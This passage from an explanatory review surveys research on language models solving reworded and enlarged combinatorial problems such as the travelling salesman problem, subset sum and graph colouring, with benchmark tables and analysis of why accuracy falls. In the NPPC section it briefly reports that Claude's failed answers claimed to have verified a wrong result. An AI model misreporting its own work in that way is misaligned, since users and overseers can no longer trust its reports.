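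Accuracy fell as the maps grew from four cities to nine. The clearest figures by size are for OPRO, a method that prompts the model up to 80 times and shows it how its earlier answers scored. With five cities, GPT-4o found the best tour every time in all versions, but five cities allow only 12 tours, so 80 attempts are enough to try them all. With nine cities, it solved 36% of the textbook instances, 5% of the stories and none of the inverted textbook instances. Each size had only 25 maps, so 36% is nine maps.

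The pattern does not hold for every problem. Wording made little difference to GPT-4o's knapsack scores on random instances. On knapsack instances that the greedy rule fails to solve, GPT-4o did better on the inverted version, scoring 36.7% against 18.0% with step-by-step reasoning. Duchnowski and colleagues list several possible reasons without settling on one.

### Stories and solver code

The stories lowered GPT-4o's score by 37.1 points on average when it wrote a program for Gurobi, far more than in any other condition, even though Gurobi does the search. On the seating plan, GPT-4o's programs nearly always ran, but 44% of the final answers were valid tours that were too long. Gurobi solves exactly the problem it receives, so in these cases GPT-4o had either written down the wrong conditions or misread the solver's output.

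A story can evidently also lower performance by prompting a recurring programming error, even when the model understands the task. In one graph-colouring story, an organiser assigns taekwondo fighters to warm-up rooms so that no two opponents share a room. GPT-4o's programs for this story failed to run 98.7% of the time, although the model solved 53.3% of the same instances by thinking step by step.

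Duchnowski and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o did poorly because it failed to recognise the problem. They began the prompt with a sentence naming the textbook problem that the task resembled. For the seating plan story, accuracy fell from 31.3% to 30.7% with a worked example and from 54.0% to 46.7% with solver code, so a failure to recognise the problem did not explain GPT-4o's errors there.

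### Reasoning models

Duchnowski and colleagues tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. Neither did consistently worse on the reworded problems, but their scores varied widely. When R1 wrote solver code for the TSP, it solved 82.0% of the textbook instances, 92.7% of the instances reworded as one story and 50.0% of those reworded as another. When it answered in text, it solved 34.7% of the textbook instances and an average of 22.7% across the stories. Duchnowski and colleagues take this variation as evidence against a robust reasoning mechanism.

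For the TSP, the detailed results from Duchnowski and colleagues suggest instead that the wording changed how often R1 finished, but hardly ever whether a finished answer was right. Across all eight versions, R1 returned 327 readable tours in its own text, and 326 were optimal. Qwen3 returned 171, all optimal. Nearly every failure was a reply without a usable tour. The team read 100 of R1's failed replies across the three problems and found that 93 had reached the limit of about 10,000 tokens before settling on an answer. The finished replies were probably for the smallest maps, so this does not show that R1 would have solved the rest with a higher token limit.

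The failures with solver code were also mostly practical. Duchnowski and colleagues read another 100 failures, of which 41 involved extra text after the answer, which often broke the required format. Another 32 came from Python errors, most often an unclosed bracket, and about 20 involved mistakes in copying the instance.

Duchnowski and colleagues also searched the models' reasoning for the names of the textbook problems. When R1 answered in its own text, it named the TSP in 97% of the textbook instances, 51% of the inverted ones and 46% of the stories. Qwen3 did so in 14%, 16% and 8%. A mention is weak evidence of the method used, because R1 often named the textbook problem in the inverted versions to note that the problem it had been given was different.

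Inverted graph colouring is the only case in which R1 clearly failed at the task itself. With textbook wording, it solved every instance under the usual rule but only 38% when the rule was inverted, although it named graph colouring in all of them. Its answer broke the stated rule in 74 of the 150 inverted textbook instances, but in only one of the 450 that presented the inverted rule through a story, such as a party where only people who used to date may attend together. R1 could follow the unusual rule when a story made its purpose clear. With textbook wording, it may have fallen back on the usual rule or assumed that the user had stated the rule backwards.

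These models date from 2024 and 2025, and R1's results depended heavily on its token limit, so the scores are not a guide to current models.

### Addition with other symbols

Replacing a task's symbols is a simpler way to make it unfamiliar. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested models on adding two whole numbers of up to 20 digits, first written normally and then with letters replacing the ten digits. The models' accuracy ranged from 73.8% to 99.8% with digits. According to the paper's summary, it fell to 7.5% or less with letters, but the detailed results in the latest version, from September 2025, include higher scores.

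| Model | Digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 99.2% | 56.0% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns and have not learned the rules of addition. However, their prompt makes the version with letters much more laborious. It provides an addition table with 55 entries and two worked examples, but not the digit each letter stands for, so the model has to look up every column and every carry. A sum of two 20-digit numbers can take 39 lookups, so occasional slips add up here too. If the model got 95% of lookups right, only about 14% of such sums would be correct.

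The rate at which accuracy falls as numbers get longer could show whether such slips are the cause, but the results conflict. In one experiment with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 55% for numbers of one to three digits, 24% for four to six and 9% for seven to nine. Each extra digit cut accuracy by about a quarter, which is consistent with independent slips. In another experiment, the same model's accuracy fell from 29% for one to three digits to 0.07% for four to six, which is too steep a drop for independent slips to explain.

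*Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) gave models a dictionary for translating the new symbols back into ordinary digits, and used numbers of only three to five digits. When the symbols were meaningless strings of letters, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o1 were right every time, R1 96% of the time and GPT-4o 94%. New symbols therefore cause little difficulty when a model can translate them and the sum is short.

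De Leeuw and colleagues then used words in place of the usual symbols, so that a sum such as 34825 + 6071 read as a question about the capital of France. On sums disguised as questions with one-word answers, GPT-4o and R1 both fell to 40%, while o1 scored 94% and DeepSeek-V3 88%. GPT-4o never answered the disguise question, but it got the sum wrong more often. The test had only five sentences at each level, repeated ten times, so one confusing sentence could change a score by 20 points. De Leeuw and colleagues conclude that language models have no genuine reasoning abilities, which is hard to reconcile with o1's results.

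### What could explain the losses

A model may be less accurate on reworded problems because it recites textbook solutions. It might also misread the story, follow the usual rule instead of the unusual one in the problem, or make mistakes while translating the problem into a familiar form.

Misreading cannot explain much of GPT-4o's drop in performance on the inverted TSP. The textbook prompt and its inverted version have the same number of words, and GPT-4o handled an inverted goal in the stories. Misreading is a more plausible explanation where the stories are long. With four cities, they have about twice as many words as the textbook version. The order of the information may also matter. *The Curse of Verbalization*, by Zhou, Zou and colleagues, reports that models reason better about mathematical problems when the text presents facts in the order the solution uses them.

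The evidence that models apply the ordinary rule out of habit differs between problems. Duchnowski and colleagues checked how many wrong answers to inverted instances would have been right under the ordinary rule. For GPT-4o, the average over the three problems was 10% with a worked example and 16% with solver code, and they concluded that the errors had a deeper cause than misreading a word. But nearly all of these cases came from graph colouring, where the shares were 29% and 47%. For the TSP, when GPT-4o answered without a program, only about 1% of its wrong tours were the shortest one, compared with about 8% for random wrong answers. GPT-4o was clearly following the instruction to look for a long tour, but it was worse at finding the longest tour than the shortest.

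Yan and colleagues tested the effect of habit more directly by replacing digits with other digits, such as swapping 0 and 1, in addition to replacing them with new symbols. On numbers of up to three digits, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.4% with new symbols and 1.3% with swapped digits. Both versions require the model to set aside ordinary notation, but only the swapped digits already have another meaning. The result comes from one small model.

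The extra work of translation probably explains much of the gap between Yan and colleagues' results and those of De Leeuw and colleagues. It may also explain R1's lower scores on the TSP stories, if the stories made it reason for longer and so run out of tokens more often.

Recitation remains the best explanation for GPT-4o's results on the inverted TSP. GPT-4o did about as well on the inverted stories as on the ordinary ones, so it had some method for finding long tours, but it used that method less successfully when the text resembled the textbook problem. A study could give a firmer answer by using a fixed set of maps and adding a control for each of the other explanations.

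| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the story | Show two tours and ask which is better under the story's rules | The model often picks the wrong one |
| Habit | State the same unusual rule with and without the textbook terms | The model does worse with the textbook terms, and its errors fit the usual rule |
| Cost of translation | Have the model first write out the distance grid and the goal, then solve that text in a new conversation with a generous token limit | The loss disappears in the second conversation |

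The first control is Wu and colleagues' comprehension check, which EHOP lacks. If a model passed this check but still did worse on the stories, even when given a correct grid and enough tokens to finish, the most likely remaining explanation would be that it depends on the textbook presentation.

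## Tests that enlarge the instance

A model that depends on familiar wording may still use a sound method, and enlarging the instance tests that method. Outsiders rarely know how large the instances in a model's training data were, so researchers measure how accuracy changes with instance size and try to infer the model's method from the shape of the decline.

### OPRO

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this kind. It introduced OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), the method of repeated attempts that Duchnowski and colleagues later used. The first prompt describes a map and gives five random tours with their lengths. The model proposes up to eight new tours, a program measures them, and the next prompt includes them with their lengths. The table gives the average optimality gap on five maps of each size, with cities placed at random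 in a square.

| Cities | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo | text-bison | Nearest neighbour | Farthest insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.0% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.4% | 9.4% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 4.4% | 30.4% | 16.0% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 11.0% | 133.0% | 219.8% | 19.7% | 9.8% |

Farthest insertion is a variant of the insertion heuristic. For each remaining city, it finds the position where inserting the city would lengthen the tour the least. It then adds the city whose insertion at its best position would lengthen the tour the most.

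With ten cities, all three models found the best tour on all five maps. GPT-4 needed 9.6 rounds on average, which means it proposed at most about 77 of the 181,440 possible tours. Random proposals would almost never succeed so quickly, so GPT-4 must have used the map or the earlier tours to guide its search. At 20 cities, farthest insertion did better than every model. At 50 cities, GPT-4 was about level with it. GPT-4's tours were on average 11.0% longer than the best tour and farthest insertion's were 9.8% longer, but five maps are too few to tell these results apart. The other two models were far behind. For comparison, visiting 50 scattered cities in random order gives a tour roughly 350% longer than the best one.

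When GPT-4 found the best tour, it also needed more rounds on larger maps, averaging 58.5 with 15 cities and 195.5 with 20. Any fixed limit on rounds would therefore lower the success rate as maps grew, even if the model proposed improvements in the same way at every size. OPRO also calculates tour lengths for the model, so its results do not show how well a model can work through an instance alone.

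### NPPC

Later benchmarks test models without this outside help. *NPHardEval*, by Fan and colleagues (2024), includes the TSP but has a finite set of instances, which its makers update regularly. NPPC, the benchmark of 25 NP-complete problems, can generate instances of any size. Yang and colleagues (not the group behind OPRO) released it in April 2025 and later revised it. They tested ten models on its 12 "core" problems, including the TSP. Subset sum is one of the other 13, and the published results contain no scores for it.

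Each prompt describes the problem, gives one solved example and presents the new instance. For the TSP, the model must find a tour no longer than a stated limit. The table shows results for four of the models, with each model's score given as the percentage it solved of the 90 maps at each level.

| Cities | Limit | Limit per city | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
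| 5 | 100 | 20.0 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 79 |
| 8 | 100 | 12.5 | 99 | 98 | 76 | 62 |
| 10 | 100 | 10.0 | 97 | 90 | 59 | 53 |
| 12 | 100 | 8.3 | 99 | 83 | 40 | 28 |
| 15 | 100 | 6.7 | 87 | 86 | 22 | 31 |
| 17 | 200 | 11.8 | 78 | 80 | 16 | 30 |
| 20 | 200 | 10.0 | 62 | 54 | 8 | 30 |
| 25 | 200 | 8.0 | 24 | 51 | 2 | 19 |
| 30 | 200 | 6.7 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| 40 | 300 | 7.5 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 7 |

The levels change both the number of cities and the tightness of the distance limit, so they do not isolate the effect of size. The limit stays at 200 from 17 to 30 cities, so the average distance allowed per city falls from 11.8 to 6.7. R1's accuracy drops from 78% to 3% over the same levels, and some of that drop may come from the tighter limit.

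Two pairs of levels have the same limit per city, which makes them fairer to compare. R1's accuracy fell from 97% to 62% between 10 and 20 cities, and GPT-4o's fell from 59% to 8%. Between 15 and 30 cities, R1's fell from 87% to 3% and Claude's from 86% to 8%. If the generator draws distances from the same range at every size, a larger map has more short roads to choose from, so the same limit per city should be easier to meet. The larger size therefore seems to have lowered accuracy considerably.

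Because the program generated the maps at random, memorised answers cannot explain the high scores on the smaller ones. With 15 cities there are more than 40 billion tours, so R1 and Claude must have had some way of finding short ones. They may have used only a heuristic and a few corrections, which would be enough whenever the limit is loose.

o3-mini shows a different pattern. It failed on 21% of the five-city maps, which have only 12 possible tours, while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini failed on 7%. The difficulty of the search cannot be the reason. Replies without a usable answer are a more likely cause, as they were for R1 in Duchnowski and colleagues' tests. On the maps of 30 and 40 cities, o3-mini had the highest scores of all ten models.

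According to Yang and colleagues, NPPC brings the performance of advanced models below 10%. This is true for the TSP, where no model solved more than 7% of the largest maps, but not for every problem. At the highest level, o3-mini solved 28% of bin-packing and 29% of graph-colouring instances. Claude solved 74% of the hardest instances of the superstring problem, which asks for a short string that contains every string on a list. Larger instances are evidently not always harder for a language model, since Claude's accuracy on this problem rose from 51% at level 4 to 88% at level 8.

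### Reasoning that gets shorter

A model that follows a procedure should write more steps on a larger instance until it reaches its output limit. Yang and colleagues found that R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet first wrote more tokens as the instances became harder, and then fewer. They take the decrease as a sign that the models' reasoning had failed.

They also read R1's reasoning on instances it failed to solve. In some cases R1 started with a reasonable plan, skipped the calculations because they would take too long, and gave what it called "an educated guess". In others it repeated the same observation without making progress. Claude's failed answers were usually shorter. Claude outlined a method, left out most of the calculation, and claimed to have verified a wrong result.

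Another of R1's habits is closer to pattern matching. On the vertex cover problem, which asks for a small set of points that touches every connection in a network, R1 suggested reusing the list of points from the solved example in the prompt. It pointed out that the new network had different connections, but then returned to the old list and tried to adapt it. These are selected examples, and Yang and colleagues do not report how often each kind of failure occurred.

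A model that produces a shorter chain may still have a procedure but stop because the remaining work looks too long, as R1's comments suggest. A model that stops for this reason will still fail on large instances, as would one without a procedure.

Raising the output limit tests whether a model failed because it ran out of tokens. QwQ-32B reached its limit of 7,500 tokens in about 65% of its replies across all problems and levels. Yang and colleagues raised the limit to 32,768 tokens and found no significant improvement in its overall success rate. Some of its replies gave a final answer and then repeated it until the tokens ran out.

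### How slips add up

Even a model that attempts every step can lose accuracy through occasional errors, as in the earlier example of a 100-step calculation. If each of *n* steps is independently correct with probability *q*, the probability that all are correct is $q^n$. At 99.9% reliability per step, a model completes 1,000 steps without error 37% of the time and 10,000 steps almost never. To have an even chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly, it must average no more than about one error per 1,440 steps.

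Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, measured this kind of decline on four simple tasks. The models had to add a list of whole numbers up to 100, decide whether a string of brackets is properly nested, decide whether a string contains an even number of 1s, or return the number at a given position in a list. The inputs had between 2 and 500 items, with 100 instances of each size. The five models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, were from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family of smaller models trained on R1's output.

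Laber and colleagues fitted the results with the curve

$$p(n) = p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)\,e^{-n/\nu},$$

where *p*(*n*) is the probability of a correct answer on an input of size *n*. The curve starts at $p_0$ and falls towards a floor, $p_\infty$. The floor matters because a guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question. The number ν measures how far the model can go before its accuracy falls substantially.

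On addition, the curve fitted well, and ν rose from about 26 for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest. If independent slips cause the decline, accuracy is $q^n$, which has the same exponential form, so ν can be converted into an error rate. The smallest model would make a mistake on about 3.7% of the numbers it adds, and the largest on about 0.3%. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6. At that rate, a model in this family would need about 28 times as many parameters to add lists ten times as long with the same accuracy.

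The fit supports the idea that errors accumulate but does not prove it, because Laber and colleagues assumed an exponential curve and compared only versions with different floors. Another shape might fit equally well. Larger models also showed little sign of needing fewer tokens for a correct answer, which suggests that they carried out the steps more reliably but did not find shorter methods.

Accumulated errors explain less on subset sum and the TSP than on addition, because a mistake does not always make the final answer wrong. A model that checks all 127 non-empty subsets of seven numbers, with a 99% chance of adding up each one correctly, would get every sum right only 28% of the time. But if the instance has one solution, an error on any other subset does no harm unless the wrong total equals the target, so the model would still find the answer about 99% of the time. The dynamic-programming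 table is more fragile, because a wrong entry in one row can carry over into all the rows below it.

The fall in R1's scores on NPPC's maps is also too steep to be explained by slips alone. Nearest neighbour compares 105 distances on a map of 15 cities and 435 on a map of 30, about four times as many. If slips in such a procedure had caused all of R1's failures at 15 cities, its accuracy at 30 would have been about 56%. Even if the number of steps grew with the cube of the number of cities, accuracy would have been about a third, but it was 3%. R1 may have stopped early, as it did in the failed replies that Yang and colleagues describe, or its method may find short enough tours only on small maps. It may also have relied on patterns that work only at familiar sizes. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

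### When the prompt contains the procedure

A more direct way to test whether a model can carry out a procedure is to give it one. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, wrote out complete arithmetic procedures in the prompt. Each begins with two numbers, $S_1$ and $S_2$. Every later step combines two earlier values by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, for example

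$$S_3 = S_1 + S_2, \qquad S_4 = S_3 - S_2, \qquad S_5 = S_4 / S_2.$$

The model has to return the last value. It does not need to recognise a problem, choose a method or search for a solution, so difficulty with those steps cannot explain a failure.

Panda and colleagues tested 15 models with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step procedures. Even Kimi-K2.5, the largest model tested, lost more than 55 percentage points, as did OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Output limits are unlikely to be the main cause, because each model could write up to 32,768 tokens, and when a failed attempt reached this limit, Panda and colleagues reran it with the longest context the model supports.

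Average accuracy also fell by about 24 points when steps could use values from up to seven steps earlier, instead of only the most recent. This fits the theoretical result of Kraus and colleagues that long chains of thought are difficult to extend partly because the model has to find the current version of a recorded value.

Many of the failures were not simple arithmetic errors. In some replies, the model gave no answer, answered before completing the procedure, or wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained. After a wrong first answer, a model almost never gave the right one later in the same reply.

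The averages combine models that decline at different rates with some, such as Mistral-7B, that did poorly at every length, so they don't show how a typical model declines. A single model that solved 63% of the 5-step procedures and failed only through independent errors would solve about 0.02% of the 95-step procedures, compared with the average of 20%.

The individual steps may also get harder. If each step multiplies the two latest values, starting from 10 and 10, $S_{10}$ has 56 digits. The benchmark includes procedures that only multiply, and its makers deliberately kept cases in which the result overflows. Accuracy fell for all ranges of starting values, but keeping every intermediate value small would more cleanly separate the effect of length from that of harder arithmetic.

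Even with these doubts, the study undermines the simple inference that falling accuracy means memorisation, because models given the complete procedure still did worse as it became longer. The result also counts against assuming that a model can carry out a method because it can state it.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about such declines began with *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy collapsed once the puzzles passed a certain size. Panda and colleagues note that the models could fail even when the prompt contained the full solution procedure.

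Critics objected that some of the larger puzzles required answers longer than the models could write. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for *n* disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 1,023 moves for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. At ten tokens per move, the list for 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens, which would not fit in a 256,000-token context window. Even with enough room, a model that got each move right 99.99% of the time would complete the list without a mistake only about 4% of the time. Failure at that size is therefore no evidence that the model does not understand the puzzle.

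Another objection was that some instances had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together. With six pairs and a boat that holds three, no sequence of crossings works. If a scoring program counts every such instance as a failure, those failures result from an error in the test.

Critics also pointed out that models could write a short program that prints the moves for the Tower of Hanoi. This is good evidence that a model can state the procedure, which is widely available online, but it does not answer the original finding, which was about whether the models could carry out the steps themselves.

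The objections about length and unsolvable instances do not explain failures on solvable puzzles whose answers fit easily within the limit. Panda and colleagues cite a follow-up study by Varela and colleagues (2025), which found that performance varies substantially with task design as well as complexity. A collapse on one puzzle is therefore a poor basis for a general claim about reasoning. The objection about length is weaker for subset sum and the TSP, because the answer is short even when the search for it is long. A tour of 40 cities, for example, is a list of 40 labels.

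### Subset sum and newer models

The most recent tests of subset sum without tools come from Wu and colleagues' study of token use, published in November 2026. To distinguish a lack of tokens from a lack of ability, they let each model reason for up to 16,000 tokens, cut the reasoning off at intervals of 1,000, and asked for an answer based on the reasoning so far. This gives a curve of accuracy against token use for each task and size.

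On lists of 80 numbers, Nemotron-253B needed fewer tokens to reach 50% accuracy on subset sum than on sorting. Such a list has about 10²⁴ subsets, so the model can have tried only a tiny fraction of them. But long lists usually have many solutions, so success on them does not by itself show that a model could find the only solution in a short list.

When Wu and colleagues asked models to find the four numbers in a list whose sum is closest to a target, Nemotron-253B's accuracy with 10,000 tokens did not always fall as the list grew. This fits their suggestion that models try only a few plausible candidates.

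In NPPC, the core problem closest to subset sum is to divide a list into a given number of groups so that the sum of the squared group totals does not exceed a limit. That sum is smallest when the totals are equal, so the task amounts to balancing the groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 98% of the instances with 10 numbers, 62% of those with 200 numbers in three groups, and 14% of those with 300. R1 solved 100%, 7% and 2% of the same instances.

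Long lists are usually easy to balance, even with the simple rule of placing each number in the group with the smallest total. Much of the difficulty is probably keeping track of the list, because the answer must assign every number to a group. In one failed attempt on a long list, R1 counted the items one at a time.

There seem to be no published results on either problem for the strongest models of autumn 2026 working without tools. METR and other evaluators now concentrate on long software tasks, in which a model can run programs. The instance sizes at which the models of 2025 failed therefore can't be used to predict where current models would fail.

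The newest results that include the TSP come from *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used drawings of ten kinds of problem to test models that accept images. It reports the TSP together with the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which requires only a round trip along existing roads. On these two problems combined, Gemini 3.0 Flash gave a valid answer 67.0% of the time, OpenAI's o4-mini 49.5% and GPT-4o 19.5%.

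Li and colleagues also give each valid tour a quality score, the length of a reference tour divided by the length of the model's tour, and count invalid answers as zero. Gemini averaged 58.4% and o4-mini 19.3%. Dividing these averages by each model's share of valid answers gives about 87% for Gemini's valid tours and 39% for o4-mini's. On a map of 20 scattered cities, visiting them in random order would score about 37%. When every pair of cities is joined by a road, any order of the labels is a valid tour, so a model can give a valid answer without reading any distances from the picture. The scores combine maps of different sizes, so they do not show how quickly either model's tours get worse as cities are added.

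## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on solved instances

Researchers who train a model on one of these problems know which instances they added, so they can say how far a test departs from them. The two main methods are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. In fine-tuning, researchers train an existing model further on instances paired with good answers, and it learns to imitate those answers. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

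### Route-finding networks

Researchers had already used both solved examples and reinforcement learning to train specialised networks that take in a map and output a tour. *On Learning Paradigms for the Travelling Salesman Problem* (2019) found that both methods could produce nearly optimal tours on maps of a fixed size. On maps larger than those in training, networks trained by reinforcement learning did better than those trained to imitate solved examples.

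*Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Joshi, Cappart and colleagues, 2020) reported that the best networks of the time came close to classical solvers when trained on very small maps, but that what they learned did not carry over to maps of practical size. The paper concluded that better generalisation would require changes to the network's layers, the training method and the way researchers evaluate results. POMO's 72% gap on TSPLIB's largest maps is a later example of the same failure.

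These specialised networks usually block any city they have already visited, which guarantees a valid tour. A language model writes its tour as ordinary text and can repeat or omit a city, so it also has to learn to produce valid tours.

### GPT-3.5 trained on ten-city maps

Masoud, Abdelhay and Elhenawy (2024), in *Exploring Combinatorial Problem Solving with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 400 ten-city maps, made by taking the first ten points from TSPLIB files. They tested the model on 30 random maps of each size from 10 to 22 cities, and on 30 maps of 27 cities. The table shows the median optimality gap among valid tours.

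| Cities | Before fine-tuning, no examples | Fine-tuned, one answer | Fine-tuned, best of eleven answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 15 | 69% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 132% | 32% | 8.9% |
| 22 | 128% | 50% | 12.4% |

Masoud and colleagues conclude that the model generalised well to larger maps, but its median gap rose from 1.8% to 50% when the number of cities little more than doubled, and the share of valid tours also fell. Some of its skill clearly carried over, since with 22 cities, typically only about one random tour in 2,000 was as short as the model's.

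Small gaps are easier to achieve on the test maps than on maps with evenly scattered cities, so the two sets of gaps are not comparable. In one printed example with 11 cities, six are within about 140,000 units of each other, while the best tour is about 45 million units long. If a tour visits these six consecutively, their order changes its length by less than 2% of the best length.

The answer format also became harder to follow as the maps grew, because the model had to write out every distance between cities before giving its tour. That took 100 numbers for ten cities and 729 for 27. In one printed reply for 27 cities, the model reached its token limit before completing a tour. The distances were also unreliable; the first one in that reply is 349,062, but the coordinates give about 533,000. Even a sound method would give poor tours with distances like these, so the decline does not show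 whether the model had learned one.

### Half a million solved maps

In September 2025, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, separately on each of seven optimisation problems, using 500,000 solved instances per problem. For the TSP, they used a much larger and more varied set of maps, each with 10 to 100 cities either scattered evenly or grouped in one of two clustered layouts. They took the tours from the solver LKH and describe them as optimal for maps of this size.

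The prompt gives the coordinates of each city, along with its two nearest neighbours and their distances. The model writes the tour and its length without a chain of thought. Training adjusted only small matrices added to the network, a common way to save memory.

The second stage was reinforcement learning on at most 3,200 further instances. A readable TSP answer earns 0.2 points. Visiting every city exactly once earns another 0.5, and returning to the start earns 0.3. The quality of the tour adds

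$$\frac{1}{1+\text{gap}},$$

so the best tour earns 2 points in total and a valid tour that is 25% too long earns 1.8. The model writes eight answers to each instance, and training favours those that score above the average of the eight. The method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

In testing, the model again writes eight answers, and a program keeps the shortest valid one. The table compares its results with those of general models on the TSP and on vehicle routing, in which vans with limited capacity deliver to customers from one depot. The gaps cover only valid answers.

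| Model | TSP: valid | TSP: gap | Vehicle routing: valid | Vehicle routing: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 33.8% | 15% | 76.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 24.5% | 30% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48% | 71.0% | 26% | 30.5% |
| o3-mini | 91% | 306% | 50% | 139% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 89% | 2.30% | 59% | 6.02% |
| with reinforcement learning | 91% | 2.32% | 80% | 8.27% |
| with the best of eight answers | 100% | 1.07% | 100% | 4.53% |

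The comparison somewhat favours the fine-tuned model, because the general models had no training on this prompt format and were prompted to give a solution directly. The prompt also included a random valid solution as an example. o3-mini's high share of valid tours and very large gap are roughly what it would get by returning tours little better than the random one. DeepSeek-R1 did try to work out a solution on a 48-city map, but after writing more than 10,000 tokens and switching between several methods, it gave a tour that repeated many cities.

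Fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement on the TSP. Reinforcement learning had little effect there, but it helped more on problems with limits such as vehicle capacity, which the model often exceeded slightly after fine-tuning alone. Reinforcement learning raised the share of valid vehicle-routing answers from 59% to 80%. The average gap also rose, which Jiang and colleagues attribute mainly to the additional instances the model could now solve, rather than to worse answers on the others.

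The next table gives the average TSP gap by size, with 100 maps in each group. The farthest-insertion results are measured after a local search improves the tour. OR-Tools is a general routing program that also uses heuristics.

| Cities | Trained model, best of eight | Nearest neighbour | Farthest insertion | OR-Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–30 | 0.14% | 19.4% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| 40–60 | 0.70% | 24.1% | 4.4% | 2.6% |
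| 70–100 | 1.34% | 26.2% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The trained model had the smallest gap at every size. On vehicle routing, its gap grew faster, from 1.70% on the smallest maps to 7.24% on the largest, where parallel savings, a standard heuristic, had a smaller gap of 6.12%.

### What the fine-tuned model learned

The model cannot have got these results by recalling stored tours, because the random maps practically never repeat. It also doesn't depend on the prompt's list of nearest neighbours. When Jiang and colleagues trained another version without the list, the average gap on the TSP rose only from 1.07% to 1.17%, and all tours were still valid. That version must have chosen each next city from the coordinates alone.

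The model had also learned a better method than the nearest-neighbour rule. With one answer per map, its valid tours of 70 to 100 cities were 3.4% too long on average, compared with 26% for nearest neighbour. The model writes no intermediate steps, but it can use the route so far when it writes each city, which is enough for a method that builds a tour city by city. The rule it applies at each step is unknown.

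Many of the model's invalid tours look like occasional slips. On the largest maps, 82% of single answers were valid. If failures were independent of the map, at least one of two answers would be valid with probability 1 − 0.18² ≈ 97%, which matches the figure Jiang and colleagues report. If the model had been unable to handle certain maps, a second attempt would have helped less.

The model also did well on new layouts. The gap was 1.41% on maps with cities grouped around seven random centres, and 1.23% on maps with half the cities clustered and half scattered. All the tours were valid. But the training data already included maps with two and three clusters, so the new layouts differed mainly in the number of clusters and how widely they spread.

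On five TSPLIB maps with 51 to 76 cities, the gap averaged about 2.7%. Qwen may have seen these public maps in its original training, but it does not seem to have recited memorised tours. It found the best tour on only one of the five, and its largest gap, 4.54%, was on berlin52, one of the best-known maps in the collection.

Fine-tuning therefore gave the model a heuristic that works well on unseen maps similar to those in training. The result also held for two other base models. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B reached gaps of 1.17% and 1.03% after the same training, although 6% of Llama's answers were still invalid.

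Jiang and colleagues report no TSP tests with more than 100 cities, the largest size in training, so their results don't show whether the heuristic works beyond the training sizes. The 500,000 training maps were spread over 91 sizes, so the model was trained on about 5,500 examples of each and could have learned patterns specific to particular sizes. Masoud and colleagues' model, which was trained on only one size, declined rapidly above it, which shows that this is a real possibility. Testing Jiang and colleagues' model on 120, 150 and 200 cities would help to settle the question. So would leaving maps of 50 to 60 cities out of the training data and testing on those sizes, which would avoid prompts and answers longer than any in training.

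### Reinforcement learning without solved examples

*NP-Engine*, from October 2025, and its revision *Forge*, which Li and colleagues released in May 2026, report the same main experiment. A version of Qwen2.5-7B was trained with reinforcement learning alone, with no solved examples to imitate. The model wrote a chain of thought and an answer, up to 4,096 tokens in all, and a program scored the result.

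A correctly formatted answer earns 1 point and an incorrectly formatted one loses 1. An invalid solution loses another 1.5 points, while a valid one gains a quality score between 0 and 1. For the TSP, this score is the length of the reference tour divided by the length of the model's tour.

The *Forge* version describes training on 15,000 instances of ten problems, in three stages that each went from easy to hard. The table gives results for route tasks (the TSP and the Hamiltonian cycle problem) and subset tasks (subset sum, knapsack and set cover, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list). Average quality counts invalid answers as zero.

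| Model | Route tasks: valid | Route tasks: quality | Subset tasks: valid | Subset tasks: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 3.5% | 1.0% | 26.7% | 15.2% |
| after reinforcement learning | 98.2% | 28.9% | 93.7% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4o | 52.0% | 29.6% | 14.7% | 9.3% |
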